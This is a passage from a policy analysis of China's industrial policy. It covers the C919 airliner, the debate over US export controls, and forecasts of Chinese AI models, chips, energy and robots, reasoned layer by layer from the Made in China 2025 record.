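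Airlines have thin profit margins and care more about fuel and maintenance costs than about a plane's price, so a rival airline whose jets are 5 percent more efficient can undercut them. COMAC's C919 weighs about 3 percent more per passenger than the A320neo and has a shorter range. Foreign customers would also need a worldwide network for parts and repairs, which COMAC lacks.

China is developing its own engine for the C919, the CJ-1000A, which was originally due to enter service in 2020. Its designers had to start again because the first version relied heavily on Western suppliers, so a technology embargo could have stopped it. The engine is now due in 2030, which Aboulafia considers optimistic. As of November 2025, nobody had tested it on a C919. Aboulafia thinks China could build an entirely Chinese version of the plane by about 2035, but that it would be uncompetitive abroad because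 Airbus and Boeing choose the best parts from anywhere.

Foreign regulators are another obstacle. COMAC has not sought certification from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The European Union's regulator began its evaluation in 2021 and says it cannot finish before 2028. Chinese state media reported 1,061 orders for the C919 in 2023, but by 2025 only Chinese-owned airlines had confirmed any. COMAC's smaller and much less competitive C909 has done slightly better abroad. Airlines in Laos and Vietnam began flying it in 2025.

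### Persistence and export controls

Chan warned the commissioners against taking much comfort from these delays or relying on the difficulty of the engineering. He said China has been trying to develop an aviation industry for decades and will probably keep going even if it runs into problems. He suggested discussing where the United States could add restrictions or create new bottlenecks, and he wanted the country to identify and support American companies that make advanced manufacturing equipment. The C919 supports his point about persistence, since it followed about three decades of failed projects. But it is only evidence that persistence can produce a working plane, which is easier than producing a competitive one.

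The main tool for such restrictions is export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad. At the end of the hearing, Commissioner Leland Miller asked the panel whether controls on key technologies were absolutely critical, useful, not important or counterproductive. Chan answered "absolutely critical", and the other two witnesses largely agreed. Miller had asked for very brief responses, so none gave reasons.

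Less than three months later, Chan sounded less certain in his review of Dou's book. He wrote that advances by Huawei and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had raised questions about whether the restrictions had "ultimately backfired" by speeding up China's technological development. He left those questions open, noting only that Dou's book does not address them. He did say that sanctions had "jolted" China's chip industry into action. The review is consistent with his answer at the hearing, because controls can make China try harder while also denying it the machines it needs.

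Others argue that the controls backfired. *Backfire* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, contends that the US restrictions hurt American firms and that Huawei is more innovative than it was before them. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said he is grateful for the pressure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, though he has an interest in persuading Washington that controls don't work. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* is more moderate, finding that the controls disrupted China's access to leading-edge chips and equipment but "clearly accelerated" its drive for self-reliance.

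The claim about China's motivation is convincing, but it doesn't show that the controls backfired. China set its 2030 goal eight years before the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, and Huawei was designing backup chips before it was blacklisted in 2019. SMIC's costs and yields suggest that China would be making better chips if it could still buy EUV machines. The controls on DUV machines were looser, and Chinese companies had about two years to stockpile them before the Netherlands extended its restrictions to more models in September 2024.

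US policy has since become less consistent. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider licenses for some advanced AI chips case by case, allowing some sales it had previously blocked, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China a Confusing Cocktail*. Such sales may reduce the pressure on Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, but they don't help SMIC make advanced chips without EUV machines.

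## What the record implies for forecasts of Chinese AI

AI was not one of the ten sectors in Made in China 2025, so the plan's record can inform forecasts of Chinese AI only by analogy. Chan sometimes compares AI with cars and other industries, but his forecasts rest mostly on direct evidence about Chinese AI companies, chips and power supply. Using the plan's successes and failures to predict where in AI China will do well goes beyond what he argues.

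### What Chan says about AI

In his February 2025 testimony, Chan presented AI as an example of Chinese companies adapting to American restrictions. DeepSeek had used better algorithms in its V3 and R1 language models to get more out of limited computing power. Other Chinese companies had tried smuggling chips, renting them through cloud services and repurposing gaming chips.

Four months later Chan led a paper for the think tank RAND on the whole "AI stack", the layers on which AI depends, from energy and chips to models and applications. Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Full Stack*, expected state policy to speed up Chinese AI, though they credited private companies with most of the growth so far. They thought China would probably remain "at least a close second place" to the United States. Whether it could dominate was too soon to tell, RAND wrote in a newsletter about the paper,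 *Will China's Industrial Policy Help It Win the AI Race?* (2025). The reasons and doubts differ by layer, and some of them come from Chan's own summary, *China's AI industrial policy* (2025):

- **Chips:** State support can help China build a supply chain that withstands sanctions. But even massive support will struggle to overcome export controls, and China allocates its AI chips to companies inefficiently.
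- **Energy:** China can add power quickly, and it is building a national computing network that draws on renewable energy in its western provinces. The network has had problems with poorly built data centers.
- **Talent:** State-backed labs such as the Shanghai AI Lab do basic research and develop researchers, but China still has shortages.
- **Models:** Chinese models were closing the gap with the best American ones. Companies short of compute, however, had to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions.
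- **Applications:** Adoption was growing quickly in electric vehicles, robotics, health care and biotechnology. Beijing particularly favors "hard tech" such as industrial automation.

Chan's 2026 work is more about what China is trying to achieve. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), he argues that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that can improve the rest of the economy. Many Americans instead see a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are less convinced that current methods will soon lead to AGI, or that the first country to build it will win everything. But the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot, a Beijing startup, both say they are pursuing AGI.

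If Beijing were secretly racing, Chan would expect it to import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, take over private data centers to centralize compute, and turn away from open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. He saw none of these signs in February 2026.

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, says that China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 put AGI-linked targets into national policy. But Chan says the AI+ initiative makes no direct reference to AGI, and that officials often use the Chinese term for AGI to mean AI that isn't specialized. The dispute is partly about translation, so Chan's tests of behavior are more useful than either reading.

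The evidence on those tests has since become more mixed. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China had apparently chosen to favor domestic chips even if this meant near-term shortages, which fits Chan's view. But in July Polk and Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China discussed reports that the commerce ministry had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could affect the release of models. Leaders of Chinese labs reported no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, nonetheless expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable. By Chan's test, that would be a sign of a race, although ordinary security worries could explain it equally well.

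If China isn't racing to AGI, it may be racing for efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world, the goals Chan (2026) names in *China is running multiple AI races*. He developed the point in testimony to a House of Representatives committee on 16 April, which Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026). He said China's top models trailed America's by "several months or more" and that compute was a large part of the reason. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered, he said, the United States would have a decisive advantage.

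Chan's newsletter on the testimony distinguishes three meanings of winning, according to a summary in Personal Learnings' *High Capacity*. If winning means having the best models, the United States leads. If it means having the strongest stack, including energy, China leads on energy. The third meaning is benefiting ordinary Americans, which Chan considers the most important and most neglected. That is a sensible goal for American policy, but it isn't enough to decide a forecast about China.

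### From the plan's sectors to the layers of AI

The argument from the plan's record has four steps:

1. Industries that many companies could enter, and in which they learned quickly, succeeded. Naughton argued this most directly, and Chan's histories of electric cars and solar power support it.
2. Industries that depended on bottleneck technologies lagged. This is Chan's explanation for chips and aircraft.
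3. The layers of AI differ in the same way. Chan calls the production of advanced chips China's main bottleneck in the near term, but he doesn't sort all the layers by this test.
4. A forecast should therefore go layer by layer, starting from the closest precedent in the plan. Chan also assesses AI by layer, but he doesn't derive his assessments from the plan's ten sectors.

Only the second step comes entirely from Chan. The table applies the argument and compares the results with what he said in his April testimony and two Brookings podcasts, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (June 2026) and *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (July 2026).

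| Layer | Closest precedent | What the precedent suggests | Chan's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electrical equipment | China leads | China has an advantage because it can add power quickly |
| Chips | Semiconductors | China lags | Huawei's chips won't match Nvidia's individually but may be good enough |
| Models | None close | Unclear | Several months or more behind in April, almost as good as the best in July |
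| Robots and vehicles | Electric cars, industrial robots | Large volumes at low cost | China will innovate faster |
| Software and AI agents | Operating systems | China lags | The field suits American strengths |

The argument works best for energy, where the precedent is also a direct cause. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind, and its own industries make the equipment. (Solar and wind run only part of the time, so the figure overstates the extra electricity.)

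The plan's record is least useful for forecasting AI models, which are the subject of most forecasts. Model development resembles the battery industry in that China has many companies that learn from one another. Z.ai, for example, adopted a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computation a model needs. But the expense may make it more like building a chip plant. On the June podcast, the technology policy specialist David Edelman pointed out that if training a leading model costs $5 billion or $10 billion, only companies with that much money can do it. The record also offers little help with forecasting talent. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a top AI conference in 2022, while Edelman backs the United States partly because it attracts researchers from everywhere.

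For robots, the plan's record is less encouraging than Chan's forecast. He says China has the world's largest and most robust supply chain for robot components, including sensors and actuators, yet China still imports most of its actuators and many of its advanced sensors. Chan may be right that China will produce robots in far greater numbers, but the best ones could depend on foreign parts. He also acknowledges that Americans lead in self-driving technology and in the AI models that control robots.

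Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) found a similar split in the AI stack. It rates China as dominant in connected devices, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in digital applications and services. This supports forecasting each layer separately, but not using the plan's sectors to do so.

### A base rate for "China will lead in AI"

A cruder approach would treat the share of the plan's sectors in which China succeeded as the probability that it will lead in AI. That share depends heavily on the definition of success.

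The base rate for forecasting success in Chinese AI can double depending only on how success is defined. If success means technological leadership, and only Rhodium's top grade counts, then rail and electrical equipment are the only successes among the plan's ten sectors, and the base rate is 20 percent. If success means meeting official targets, the base rate is 40 percent. The commission's staff found that China broadly met its goals in five sectors, but one of those was space equipment, which the plan groups with the much weaker aviation industry, so the 40 percent figure counts that combined sector as a failure.

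Changing which grades count as success matters even more. Six other sectors had mixed grades for technology, so counting everything above "weak" raises the first estimate from 20 to 80 percent. Leaving out rail, where China had largely reached its goals before the plan began, instead lowers the first estimate from 20 to 11 percent, or 1 in 9.

Rhodium's top grade for technology requires leadership, so counting only that grade best matches the claim that China will build the best models. But the resulting success rate of 20 percent (11 percent without rail) is still a poor forecast. Evidence about how far behind Chinese models are, and how much compute their makers can get, should carry much more weight than China's record in farm machinery.

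Ten sectors are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they were independent random draws, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 6 to 51 percent for 2 successes in 10, and 17 to 69 percent for 4 in 10. They were neither independent nor random, because Chinese officials chose sectors they considered important, several had a head start, and some share suppliers and skills.

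AI also differs from many of the industries in Made in China 2025 because private companies led its development and the state mostly helped. But the difference is smaller than it seems. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investment funds that backed electric cars and renewable energy now back chips and AI.

### Can scarce chips hold back the models?

A forecast by layer can mislead if it treats the layers as independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* argues that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". On that view, plentiful power and engineering talent won't make up for a lack of chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the American AI company Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic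 competes with Chinese labs and has an interest in tight export controls, but Chan agrees that the controls are slowing those labs in the near term.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to weaken this objection. Analysts said the model showed the limits of US chip controls, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026). Chan said the gap between the US and China was "much smaller than people had thought". Some of China's progress came from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but he thought K3 was too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain its performance.

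But K3 doesn't show that Chinese labs can do without American chips. They had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

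If Moonshot now releases a major model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average. If it released one every twelve months, the average would rise to six months. Moonshot would then be about three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before each release, even if every new model came as close to the frontier as before. With less compute, the new models would probably be weaker as well.

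The report describes a worst case, and the rule requires licenses rather than banning all access. But the report is still good evidence that the layers are linked, because it concerns one of the Chinese labs that had done the most to narrow the gap. Forecasts for Chinese models should therefore depend on forecasts for chips. If overseas access continues, Chinese labs will probably stay some months behind. If it ends, the gap should widen until Chinese chips can fill the shortage.

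It is unclear how soon that might happen. Chan reports that domestic companies had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent before 2023. The shift partly reflects restrictions on Nvidia's sales, so it exaggerates how far Chinese chips have caught up. On the June podcast, Chan compared China's chip industry to "a Chinese fast train trying to catch a bullet train". He was more hopeful about China's chips for running models than about its prospects of matching Nvidia.

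### A fast-moving frontier

The same comparison could apply to AI models. Solar panels changed slowly enough for Chinese companies to buy production lines from abroad and improve on them. Leading models become outdated within months, so a company can learn quickly and still remain behind.

Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, draws the opposite lesson from electric cars. He argues that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and in some areas do better. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes this easier, since better American models produce better training data. But Chinese carmakers overtook foreign ones partly by switching to a technology that made the incumbents' experience with engines less valuable, whereas Chinese AI labs mostly use the same basic methods as American ones and have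 less compute.

Chinese labs have so far kept up with a frontier that is moving very fast, but they haven't passed it. As of early December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The leading American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparing public models probably understates the gap. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research a great deal, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, a dynamic with no precedent in any of the plan's ten sectors.

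### Market share and the best models

The analogy with AI is closer for market share, where the plan had many of its successes. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, despite being less capable. Chan estimates that they offer about 90 percent of the American models' capabilities at a fraction of the cost, and compares their spread to that of Chinese cars and consumer electronics. American companies still earn far more direct revenue from their models, partly because anyone can run a downloaded model without paying its maker.

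For many uses, the capability that Chinese models lack hardly matters. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive has described as fast, capable and inexpensive. In cybersecurity, a small lead could matter much more, and Chan wants the United States to keep one. He said after K3's release that a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for its cyber abilities, might be "around the corner". China's space program, where capability mattered more than cost, is a much better precedent for cybersecurity than the country's success in selling cheap solar panels.
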